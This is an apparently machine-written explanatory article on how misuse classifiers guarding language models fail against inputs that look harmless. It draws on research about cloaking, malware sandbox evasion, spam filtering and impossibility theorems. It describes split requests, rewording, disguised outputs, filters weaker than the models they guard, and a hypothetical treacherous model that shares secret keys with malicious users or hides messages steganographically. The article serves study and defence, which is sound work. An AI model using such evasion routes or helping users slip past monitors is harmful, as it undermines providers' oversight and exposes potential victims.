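# How harmful use gets past misuse classifiers by looking innocuous, and what research on cloaking teaches

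## What a misuse classifier sees and what it must infer

A misuse classifier is an automated system that decides whether an input, an output or an account serves a harmful purpose. Security companies run them on web pages and programs, and AI companies run them on requests to language models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might send it to find and patch flaws before a release, while another user might send the same words with somebody else's program to find flaws that would let them break in. The company admits that restrictions against attackers have also created friction for people working in good faith.

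The attacker's message is a surface-benign input, meaning it looks harmless on its own but has a harmful purpose. Fraudsters and malware writers learned to look harmless long before language models existed, and researchers have spent years measuring how well defenders cope with them. Some of their findings apply to AI models, but the two cases are less alike than they first appear because the classifiers have different information to read.

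### Where a classifier can sit

A classifier can check for misuse as early as the input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattack requests. The researchers chose this domain partly because it is hard, since harmful prompts closely resemble the everyday requests of people who defend networks and somewhat resemble ordinary coding questions.

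A classifier can also read the model's output before it reaches the user. One that judges the output together with the input is an exchange classifier. When the model works as an agent, operating other software, a check can examine its actions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers offer, lists "tool guardrails" of this kind in OpenAI's kit for building agents, alongside input and output guardrails.

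The last position is the account, where the provider can weigh everything a user has done and respond to the user as well as to the message. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company makes its model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Providers can also ban accounts, which is a blunter response. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, a figure that includes bans for breaching the company's terms and regional restrictions as well as for harmful use. Providers generally combine several of these positions because no single safeguard works reliably in every context, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

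The classifier may be a second language model instructed to look for harm, a model trained for the job, or a probe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists all three in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). A probe is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. It adds little computation because the model computes those numbers anyway. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a text-reading monitor on recorded agent sessions. Calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor 72.7%. They labelled passages separately, so a harmful request followed by a refusal counts as a harmful request and a harmless reply.

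*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives each conversation two labels for every category of harm. "Intent" marks an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and "content" marks harmful material that appears in the conversation. If a conversation has intent but no content, the user tried and the model refused. Separate labels help a company track repeat offenders even when they get nothing. But a labeller still has to find the intent in the conversation, so the developer and the attacker who send the same words and code would get the same labels.

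### Why purpose has to be inferred

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether an answer does harm depends on who is asking and why. A system that judges only the content has to treat every asker alike, so it either refuses legitimate researchers or helps the occasional malicious one. Some systems try to infer the context from the rest of the conversation, but the user can make that context up. *Magnet* (2026), which proposes a detector for misuse spread over several sessions, also points out that stated intent is unreliable because anyone can claim to be a student with a class project.

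Company rules can depend on facts about the user that need not appear in the text. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids dual-use security work, which serves attack and defence equally, when the user has malicious intent or lacks proper authorisation. Anthropic, describing the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, says that context separates legitimate from harmful work in its "high-risk dual use" category: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

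In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a phishing email is just an email. It mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

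That conclusion is probably too sweeping. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves exempt material that is harmful whoever asks for it, such as sexual images of children. Anthropic's categories suggest how far this exemption might extend. The company blocks all requests to build ransomware, because it judges that they offer attackers far more than defenders, and it intends to allow requests to fix known bugs. In both cases the content of the request is nearly enough to decide whether to block it. Content is a weaker guide for requests that fall between these two, which include a great deal of ordinary professional work in computer security.

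### Three ways appearance and purpose come apart

In cloaking, the operator of a website shows harmless content to a checker and something else to intended victims. The checker might be a search engine's crawler, or a scanner that feeds a blocklist, the list of known harmful addresses that browsers warn about (older papers say blacklist). The classifier may correctly judge the page it received. Researchers who crawl search results and advertisements detect cloaking by split-view comparison, in which they fetch or run the same thing under two or more identities and compare the results.

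**Some malware does no harm while it is being checked.** Analysts run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated computer instrumented to record what the program does. Some malware stays idle there and acts only on a victim's machine, which is why researchers observe samples in more than one environment. Unlike the checker of a cloaked site, the analyst has the whole program but hasn't seen its harmful behaviour.

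**The harm lies in the context or in a combination of actions.** Misuse can look innocuous even when nothing is hidden or delayed. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) uses 144 seed tasks in six categories of misuse to test AI agents that operate a phone. Several categories, including online fraud and false information, consist of operations such as sending a message, posting a comment or writing a review. These operations are hard to tell from legitimate use, and the violation shows only in the content and the sender's purpose. In some tasks, each action is harmless on its own and the harm comes from the sequence.

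A user can also create such a combination deliberately with a split request, which is a harmful task divided into requests that each look harmless. Papers call this decomposition. The natural counter is a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier requests or sessions and uses it to judge the current one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defences of this type that analyse a stored history of a user's queries and the model's responses.

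Wording also makes misuse harder to detect. Every monitor in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) was weakest on the requests that the model would answer, because both the monitors and the model treat blunt phrasing as evidence of harm.

### Where the comparison with cloaking breaks down

A cloaked site hides content from the checker, whereas a misuse classifier on a language model can usually read the whole request and reply but lacks the context or purpose. This difference is the main limit on applying lessons from web security. Split-view comparison, the most successful technique against cloaking, works because a second visitor with a different identity can get the page that the operator withheld from the first. Sending "find vulnerabilities in my code" to the classifier a second time produces the same words, which don't show who owns the program.

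A classifier can read every word and still miss the meaning. Classifiers have to be fast, so providers sometimes guard a model with a weaker one, and Wybitul notes that adversaries can exploit the gap between them. This is closer to the web checker's situation, since the classifier misses something in the content. A stronger classifier could help with that, but not when the fact it needs is missing.

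The closest thing to a second view is evidence from outside the message. Wybitul proposes verified credentials. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their AI Snake Oil essay that someone investigating an account may have hundreds of queries to examine, and sometimes an attack that shows what they were for. Even then, the purpose can remain uncertain. Anthropic blocked a group of researchers whose activity resembled bioweapons work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which retells a New York Times report. The group had bypassed geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of the work. Anthropic acted on that pattern without knowing whether the researchers intended harm.

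### Measuring a classifier when harm is rare

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which is the rate a reviewer sees when working through a queue of alerts. Unlike the other two rates, precision depends on how common harm is. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong when harm is rare.

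Suppose a provider handles one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. It flags 90 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Precision is therefore 90 out of 1,090, near 8%, and eleven of every twelve flags point at somebody who did nothing wrong. In general, if *h* is the harmful share of all cases, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate:

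precision = *h* × *d* / (*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

Changing one rate at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags (approx.) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

When harm is rare, cutting a classifier's false positives tenfold helps far more than catching every harmful case. Axelsson (1999) showed this for systems that watch computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson assumed a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of real intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the system could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were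 to be genuine. At one per 1,000, about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms. The same arithmetic applies wherever harm is this rare.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The AUC covers every possible threshold, but a working system uses only one, which must let nearly all harmless cases pass when harm is rare. A detector with a good AUC can therefore still raise mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an example. It concerns agents that an attacker has taken over, not users with bad intentions, but the same statistics apply. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, yet it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was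 set to catch about 80% of them. At a 0.1% attack rate, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases it was measured on. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers Anthropic built to guard its models wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26.05% in a harder one. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions, so some of the errors came from misunderstanding the questions. Multiplying the 5% false-positive limit that Alfano and colleagues set by a provider's total traffic would not give a reliable count of false positives, because they calibrated the limit on deliberately challenging harmless sessions.

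The choice of threshold affects whether a classifier's errors fall more on legitimate users or on the people harmed by misuse. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

All these figures describe a fixed set of cases, but misusers adapt. An adaptive evader is an adversary who changes behaviour in response to the detector. Axelsson already expected attackers to target the detection systems themselves as more organisations installed them. Developers try to anticipate this by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure it. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes were deployed on Gemini, report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success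 of adaptive attacks. Adaptation reduces the number of misusers caught without reducing the number of false alarms. If evaders in the example above learned to halve the detection rate, the classifier would catch 45 of them instead of 90 and would still flag the same thousand innocent conversations.

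## What theory says about judging intent from an input

Since the 1980s, theorists have proved several times that no classifier can be good enough to stop every evader who adapts to it, first for computer viruses and more recently for language models. Each proof rests on assumptions about what the classifier receives, how much computing it can do or how hard evasion is. How much these results matter in practice depends on those assumptions.

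### No program detects every virus

A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no detector can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it is a virus. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. It accepts any program and always answers correctly.
2. Somebody writes a new program that contains this detector and runs it on the new program itself.
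3. If the detector answers "virus", the new program infects nothing. It is then not a virus, and the detector was wrong.
4. If the detector answers "not a virus", the new program infects other programs. It is then a virus, and the detector was wrong again.
5. The detector is wrong either way, so it can't be perfect.

The proof concerns a detector that never errs on any program, and it assumes that an author can build that detector into the program being tested. It gives one program that each detector would misclassify, but no estimate of how many real viruses a detector would miss. Cohen wrote in the same text that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, although every scheme can be evaded by some virus. In theory, some viruses have no error-free detector even when the analyst has a sample, so catching a given virus may mean accepting false alarms. Cohen was willing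 to accept both false alarms and missed viruses in a detector that caught a large number of viruses.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, called defence infeasible in large classes of systems. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, is less pessimistic, writing that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Evans recommends redefining the problem and aiming for methods that work well in practice. This seems the better reading, since the proof is about perfect detection.

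Cohen's remarks on behaviour bear more directly on intent. Under his definition, a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, though nobody would want a scanner to delete it. Even a perfect detector of self-copying would therefore not have revealed what the copying was for. Viruses also use the same system services as ordinary programs, so anyone who wants to detect them by behaviour must first define legitimate use.

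### Evaders who pay for each change

The author in Cohen's proof can write any program for free. Real evaders have costs, and Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, built these into a model of spam filtering as a game. The filter adds up evidence from the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. The spammer can change the words, at a cost for each change. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if

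cost of the cheapest disguise < gain from getting the message through

A spammer won't edit a message so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product. Given an innocent-looking message, the filter can work out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one and include their probabilities when it estimates how likely the message is to be spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. The results below are for a filter that treats blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing spam.

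| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates changes | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipates changes | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely. The filter that anticipated the additions did as well as if spammers had changed nothing, though it regained less of the lost performance when spammers used synonyms. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages, because spammers would rarely send obvious spam unaltered, so a message that looked like obvious spam was more likely to be legitimate.

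These figures assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, and that spammers still believe they face the ordinary filter. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the word-adding game never settled. Words that spammers added stopped counting as signs of innocence, so spammers dropped them, and then the words became useful again. The anticipating filter still beat the ordinary one in every round.

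*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studied a harder case for the defender, in which the classifier is public. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, reads it and may alter an input, with a penalty for doing so, before Jury classifies it. Jury scores a point when its classification is correct for the *original* input. The paper gives the example of a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict a child's success. Books are cheap, so parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread ones.

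Jury can respond well to gaming when its cost is what Hardt and colleagues call "separable". As in the books example, every state then has a price, and moving to a more expensive state costs the difference. Jury's best rule is a single threshold on price, set high enough to allow for gaming. If a place at the school is worth the price of 50 books, a school that wants families with more than 100 books should ask for 150. Families who start above 100 will buy enough to reach 150, and the others will find it too expensive. This works, but it makes honest families buy books too.

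With separable costs, an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal classifier from labelled examples. For general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that separable costs make it free to move between any two inputs in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) accepts that finding the best classifier is intractable and studies the weaker goal of finding a local optimum.

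Ignoring strategic behaviour can still be worse than modelling it imperfectly. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a classifier with 81% accuracy on unaltered spam data fell to about 54% once people could change their data in response, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A method that anticipated these changes came close to the original accuracy on several other datasets. Its designers knew the form of the function measuring how hard it was for people to change their data, but a provider has to estimate this for real misusers.

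### The cost of faking

An invented example shows which evidence a detector can rely on. Suppose an evader would spend up to 100 units of effort to pass the detector. Harmless users usually have two features that the evader lacks. Feature A, perhaps a professional tone, takes 5 units to fake. Feature B, perhaps a long record with a known employer, takes 150.

| What the detector requires | Cheapest way to pass | Evader's profit |
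|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95 |
| B | 150 | −50 |
| Either A or B | 5 | 95 |
| Both A and B | 155 | −55 |

The detector can rely on B. Once it requires B, feature A adds nothing, and accepting A as a substitute makes B worthless. This matters for any classifier that adds up evidence, because enough signs of innocence that are easy to produce can outweigh the absence of one that is hard to produce. The ordinary filter in the spam experiment failed this way when a few added words outweighed everything else in the message.

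B is reliable only with these numbers. An evader who values passing at 200 would fake B and still gain 50. One who could fake it once and use it ten times would spend 15 per pass and gain 85 each time. The defender must therefore compare the cost *per successful pass* with the gain of the most motivated evader the detector is meant to stop. B must also be something that honest users already have or can get at little cost, or the detector will block them too.

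The best features for a classifier are often ones that evaders can't change without giving up what they wanted. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, removing a malware link from a spam message makes the message look better but defeats its purpose. Similarly, the operator of a phishing site loses little by sending a harmless page to a checker, but sending that page to the victims would end the attack.

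A misuser can easily change the wording of a request to a language model. The answer seems harder to change, since a misuser who asks for something harmless gets something harmless. This suggests that a classifier should put more weight on the model's answer than on the wording of the request. But this approach fails if a misuser can get the harmful material through answers that each look harmless.

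### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that this is often possible. They begin with programs, which language models can read and write. Rice's theorem, a close relative of Cohen's result, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly judge every program in a prompt or an answer. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but cite malware detection as evidence that the task remains hard.

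They then prove a limit for answers of bounded length. It applies to a filter that judges the meaning of the answer alone, and it has three assumptions:

- The model can disguise its answer with any reversible transformation that the user requests.
- The user may be able to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know which one it is.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text is as forbidden as the original.

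Under these assumptions any answer could be a disguise for something forbidden, so the provider must forbid every answer or none.

The theorem applies to a filter that must rule out every possible disguise, whereas a working filter estimates how likely a disguise is. A soup recipe could encode almost any message, but recipes very rarely contain hidden messages. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result does not cover methods that use the prompt together with the answer, such as exchange classifiers.

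Split requests are a more serious problem, because they need no disguise. A complex text consists of simpler parts and a structure that joins them. Glukhov and colleagues write this as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where *w* is the forbidden whole, the *e*'s are its parts and *S* is the structure. Each function in a piece of ransomware may be ordinary code that many developers need. If the user requests the parts in separate conversations, a filter that handles one conversation at a time can establish only that each part is permissible. A cleverer filter of this kind wouldn't help, since its judgement of each part is already correct.

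The authors argue that even if a filter allowed only two answers, a user could in the worst case extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. But a page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 requests, which a provider that keeps any records should notice. The attack also works only if the model performs the conversion without error and control over the instructions in the prompt is weak.

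Ordinary split requests take fewer steps but require more knowledge, because the user has to know the structure and which harmless parts to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with the alphabet. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a user who knows which letters to combine already has the text. A split request helps most when the parts are hard to produce but easy to assemble. The danger therefore varies by task, and the theorem does not measure it.

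It also assumes a filter without memory. A stateful monitor could find the parts in a user's history, but the user could scatter them again across several accounts. Experiments are needed to measure how often such monitors succeed.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) recommends that testers assess how much a model's answers help an adversary infer dangerous information. Testers usually assess whether each answer is dangerous. The paper acknowledges that proper defences based on this principle would make models less useful to harmless users. This loss is hard to avoid when the individual answers are useful to everybody.

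Filtering answers works much better when the defender knows exactly what must not get out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences that protect secrets held by a model. A filter that searched each answer for a fixed set of known secrets leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The result doesn't show that the filter would stop every possible attack, because a disguised secret could still pass such a search, as Glukhov and colleagues' argument implies. Misuse classifiers rarely have the advantage of a known target, because nobody can list every harmful answer in advance.

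### Filters weaker than the model they guard

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a filter is vulnerable because it runs faster, with less computation, than the model it guards. They published a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, at a 2026 conference.

Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that the maker can lock quickly but others can open only after a set amount of computation. The steps of that computation must run one after another, so adding processors doesn't help. Cryptographers have proposed several such puzzles, and each relies on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. The revised version also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

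Under these assumptions, take any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. There then exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that:

- the harmful prompts make that model produce harmful output;
- no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

In the theorem, a filter is "significantly faster" than a model that runs for *t* steps if the filter runs for well under *t*^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if *t* is a trillion and ε is one half, the theorem covers filters that run for well under a million steps. It does not cover a filter that runs for ten billion steps, which is a hundredth of the model's.

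Ball and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters and the leading models are much larger. But parameter count is an imperfect guide, because the theorem concerns the number of consecutive steps. A small filter that reasons at length could take more steps than a large model that answers immediately.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem for stronger filters. If the model shares a secret key with the malicious user, or publishes a key for such users, then no filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation, can recognise the harmful prompts. These versions assume that the model helps the malicious user, so they apply more to a treacherous model than to ordinary misuse.

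They also prove a theorem about filters that receive both the prompt and the answer. For any model, there is a second model whose answers count as harmful under some measure of harm, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter computes for longer than the model. The result applies to exchange classifiers, which the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues does not cover, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates it in a wider framework.

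However, the measure of harm is as artificial as the model. Judging harm by it takes far more computation than the filter has. The authors accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. By contrast, an expert could recognise working instructions for a known weapon by reading them.

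### Does "no perfect filter" mean "no useful filter"?

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, taught it at MIT in April 2026. In the notes, *Lecture 18* (2026), Marinov and Fitzgerald are more careful, warning that the theorem does not make every deployed model breakable. The proof uses a new model, built around an existing one so that it will respond to the hidden prompts. It therefore doesn't cover attacks on a fixed, honestly trained model.

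The theorem establishes that for every weak filter there is some model that defeats it, which leaves open whether the filter works on other models. A regulator who wants one external filter that is certain to work on any company's model, including a malicious company's, therefore can't use one that is much weaker than the models. A company that trained its own model and can examine it is in a better position.

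Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses once thought contrived have later proved real. They cite the 2016 attack on contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. Researchers have also found that some deployed filters miss disguised requests that the model behind them can interpret. The computing gap therefore appears to be a practical weakness, even if the theorem's model is artificial.

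Later theory has narrowed the range of models that could behave like the constructed ones. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) studies models that write one token, or piece of text, at a time and keep little private information between tokens. Such models can't perform public-key steganography, hiding messages in innocent-looking text without a secret agreed in advance. This limit doesn't apply to models with external tools or a large private memory, so the result offers limited reassurance about AI agents.

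Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability, but their theorem doesn't prove this. It rules out filters much weaker than the model without showing that equally strong ones would succeed, and according to the MIT notes, prompts aimed at a strong filter might fool it too. The theorem also applies only to filters outside the model. A probe works inside the model and could in principle detect a hidden request after the model has decoded it.

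An experiment by Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, suggests that filters can do some good even though they are imperfect. They gave several types of filter increasing amounts of computation and measured how often harmful output remained. The rate fell for every model and filter, then levelled off above zero. They identified harm with a list of keywords, which can count harmless text as harmful, so some of the remaining cases may be false positives.

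How much good an imperfect filter does depends on how much effort it takes to evade, which the impossibility proofs leave out. Suppose ten people would misuse a model, and the first would spend up to 10 units of effort to succeed, the second up to 20, and so on up to 100. If the easiest evasion takes 35 units, three give up and seven continue. If the provider raises that to 65, only four continue. If somebody then publishes a method that takes 5, all ten resume until the provider blocks it. The filter is imperfect throughout, but the number of people it deters changes from week to week.

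Deterrence of this kind is least reassuring for the gravest harms, because the person who values success at 100 is the last to give up, and for a biological weapon one success may be too many. A provider can reasonably rely on a filter that lets some spam through and still want something stronger for pathogens.

All the theorems about language models concern harm that is present in the text or its consequences but hard to recognise. Dual-use requests have a simpler limit, which can be shown without cryptography. Suppose 1,000 users send the same request to find vulnerabilities in the same code, and ten of them intend to break in. A classifier that receives only the text can flag every request, with 990 false positives, or none, with ten misses. If it flags some at random, it flags the same share of both groups on average. Its AUC on these requests is 0.5 however much computing it has. To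 do better, the provider needs evidence that differs between the ten and the rest, and that would take the ten more money or effort to fake than the break-in is worth to them.

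## Crawling studies of cloaked search results and advertisements

Researchers look for cloaked search results and advertisements by split-view comparison, visiting each site once as a search engine's crawler and once as an ordinary person. The two copies are easy to fetch, but their differences are harder to interpret because many pages change between visits for innocent reasons and cloakers keep finding new ways to tell researchers from customers.

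### Telling deception from ordinary change

Much of the early work concerned search spam. A spammer sends the crawler a page stuffed with popular search terms so that it ranks well, then sends the people who click on it to a shop or a scam. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, Wu and Davison (2006) called any difference between the crawler's copy and the browser's copy "syntactic" cloaking. They used "semantic" cloaking only for differences in meaning that are likely to deceive the ranking algorithm. They checked about 1,000 examples by hand and found that many were harmless. Some sites, for instance, left advertising links out of the crawler's copy, which helps a search engine that ranks pages by their links.

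Pages also change by themselves. A college homepage that features a different professor on every visit will look cloaked to anyone who compares only two copies. Wu and Davison therefore used four:

1. Fetch the page once as a browser and once as a crawler.
2. Discard it unless the crawler's copy contains more than three words that are missing from the browser's copy.
3. Fetch the remaining pages again under both identities.
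4. Measure how much the copies differ between identities, and how much they differ within each identity.
5. Pass these measurements to a classifier trained on pages that people have labelled.

The fourth step separates cloaking from ordinary changes to a page. If two browser copies differ from each other as much as they differ from the crawler's copies, the page is probably just changing. If the browser copies agree with each other but not with the crawler's, the page is suspicious.

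The classifier reached 93% precision and 85% recall on labelled pages, about four in ten of which cloaked. Wu and Davison then ran the whole procedure on 4.4 million pages from a web directory and estimated that just over 1% of them cloaked. The word count in step 2 removed 92% of the pages. In a hand-checked sample of those that remained, 13% cloaked and the classifier's precision was 91.5%. The word count saved about eight million extra downloads, two for each page it removed. It also made cloaking much more common among the pages that reached the classifier, which helps precision.

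The researchers sent all their requests from university network addresses, so they expected to miss sites that recognise crawlers by address. They thought the method would otherwise work as long as spammers were "ambitious", because a spammer who added only a word or two to the crawler's copy could pass the first check but would gain little in the rankings.

### Hiding as evidence of spam

By 2006, some spammers were hiding pages from human investigators as well as crawlers. Wang and Ma (2006), in *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking*, studied pages that showed spam only to visitors who had clicked on a search result. Investigators who went straight to the address might get an error message or a notice that the page had been removed for abuse. Some pages sent them to what was probably a fake site for reporting spam.

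Wang and Ma's scanner visited each suspect page twice, once through a search result and once directly, and compared the domains the page sent the browser to. They reasoned that good websites don't hide content this way, so a difference was a sign of spam, and the scanner didn't need to judge whether the hidden page was harmful. Cloaking to avoid one detector can therefore make an evader easier for another to find.

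The researchers tested the scanner on 736 pages that human experts had identified as spam. It flagged 53, and a repeat scan removed two with inconsistent results. Another was a false alarm, caused by a page that rotated its destination. The remaining 50 show that at least 6.8% of the spam pages used this kind of cloaking. The scanner couldn't detect spam pages that didn't use it. Because every page was spam, the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate for innocent sites, where rotating advertisements could cause the same error.

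The scanner was more productive when Wang and Ma used it on sites with network addresses near those of known spam pages. They found 11,973 cloaked pages, which led to 241 hidden domains, many of which they had not seen before.

### How long cloaked results last

Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, followed cloaked search results over time. From March to August 2011, their system, Dagger, collected more than 47 million search results from Google, Yahoo and Bing. It searched for trending terms every four hours and for 230 pharmaceutical terms once a day, taking the top 100 results from each search. It visited each page posing as a person clicking through from the search engine, as Google's crawler, and as a person arriving directly.

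Dagger then eliminated innocent pages in stages. It first removed the pages that gave visitors and crawlers nearly identical text, which were about 90% of the total. Next, it removed pages whose text matched the snippet, the excerpt that a search engine prints under a link. The snippet is useful because it comes from the copy that the real crawler received. Finally, Dagger compared the structure of the remaining pages, since a blog's words change much more often than its layout. In a hand-checked sample of 317 Google results that Dagger had flagged, 29 were benign.

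Dagger did not visit from Google's network, so a site could tell that its crawler was an imitation. Wang and colleagues argued that this would rarely help the cloaker. Sending the scam page to the imitation crawler would expose the scam, and sending the page written for the search engine would make it pointless to check where the crawler came from. Any other harmless page would still differ from the one that customers received. In a sample of 20,000 cloaked addresses, more than half checked whether a crawler came from Google, and Dagger had detected all of them. But the sample included only pages already identified as cloaked, so it doesn't measure how many Dagger missed.

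Cloaked results disappeared faster than other results. For trending searches on Google, nearly 40% of cloaked results had left the top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results. Another 25% left over the next six days, compared with 15% overall. Cloaked results for pharmaceutical terms lasted longer on Google, with 30% gone after two days, compared with 45% for trending terms. On Yahoo, only 10% of cloaked results for pharmaceutical terms and 25% for trending terms had gone after two days.

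Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a result disappeared because the search engine had detected the cloaking or because the page had lost its rank for other reasons. The pages lasted longer than their search listings, and more than 80% were still cloaking after a week.

Most cloaked results kept their high rankings for 12 hours. Wang and colleagues concluded that cloaking is profitable whenever 12 hours of traffic earns more than it costs to get the page ranked. A search engine can therefore deter cloakers by removing their pages sooner, even if it never catches them all at the start.

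### The market in cloaking software

Spammers can buy the software that sorts visitors. In *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues examined ten cloaking packages that they had obtained through underground forums, at prices from $167 to $13,188. Forum members had mentioned the most popular package 623 times, and its author used the forums to support customers and advertise new deals.

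The packages made three types of check:

- **Network:** whether the visitor's address belonged to a search engine or security company, and which country it was in.
- **Browser:** what the visitor's software declared itself to be, and whether it could run scripts.
- **Context:** whether the visitor came from a search, had visited recently and moved through the pages in the expected order.

Cloakers also pooled what they knew about crawlers. Three of the packages came with the same subscription list, which cost $350 a year and contained 54,166 crawler addresses. The supplier updated it twice a day and let customers report their visitors to a central server, so a crawler that one customer exposed could then be recognised by all of them. A separate list covered more than 50 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations, including 30 security companies and a few universities.

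Researchers had described many subtler ways to identify a browser than this software used, but sellers had no reason to adopt them while simple checks worked. Success against these packages therefore shows how well a detector works against evaders who have not yet had to try very hard.

### Eleven views of each page

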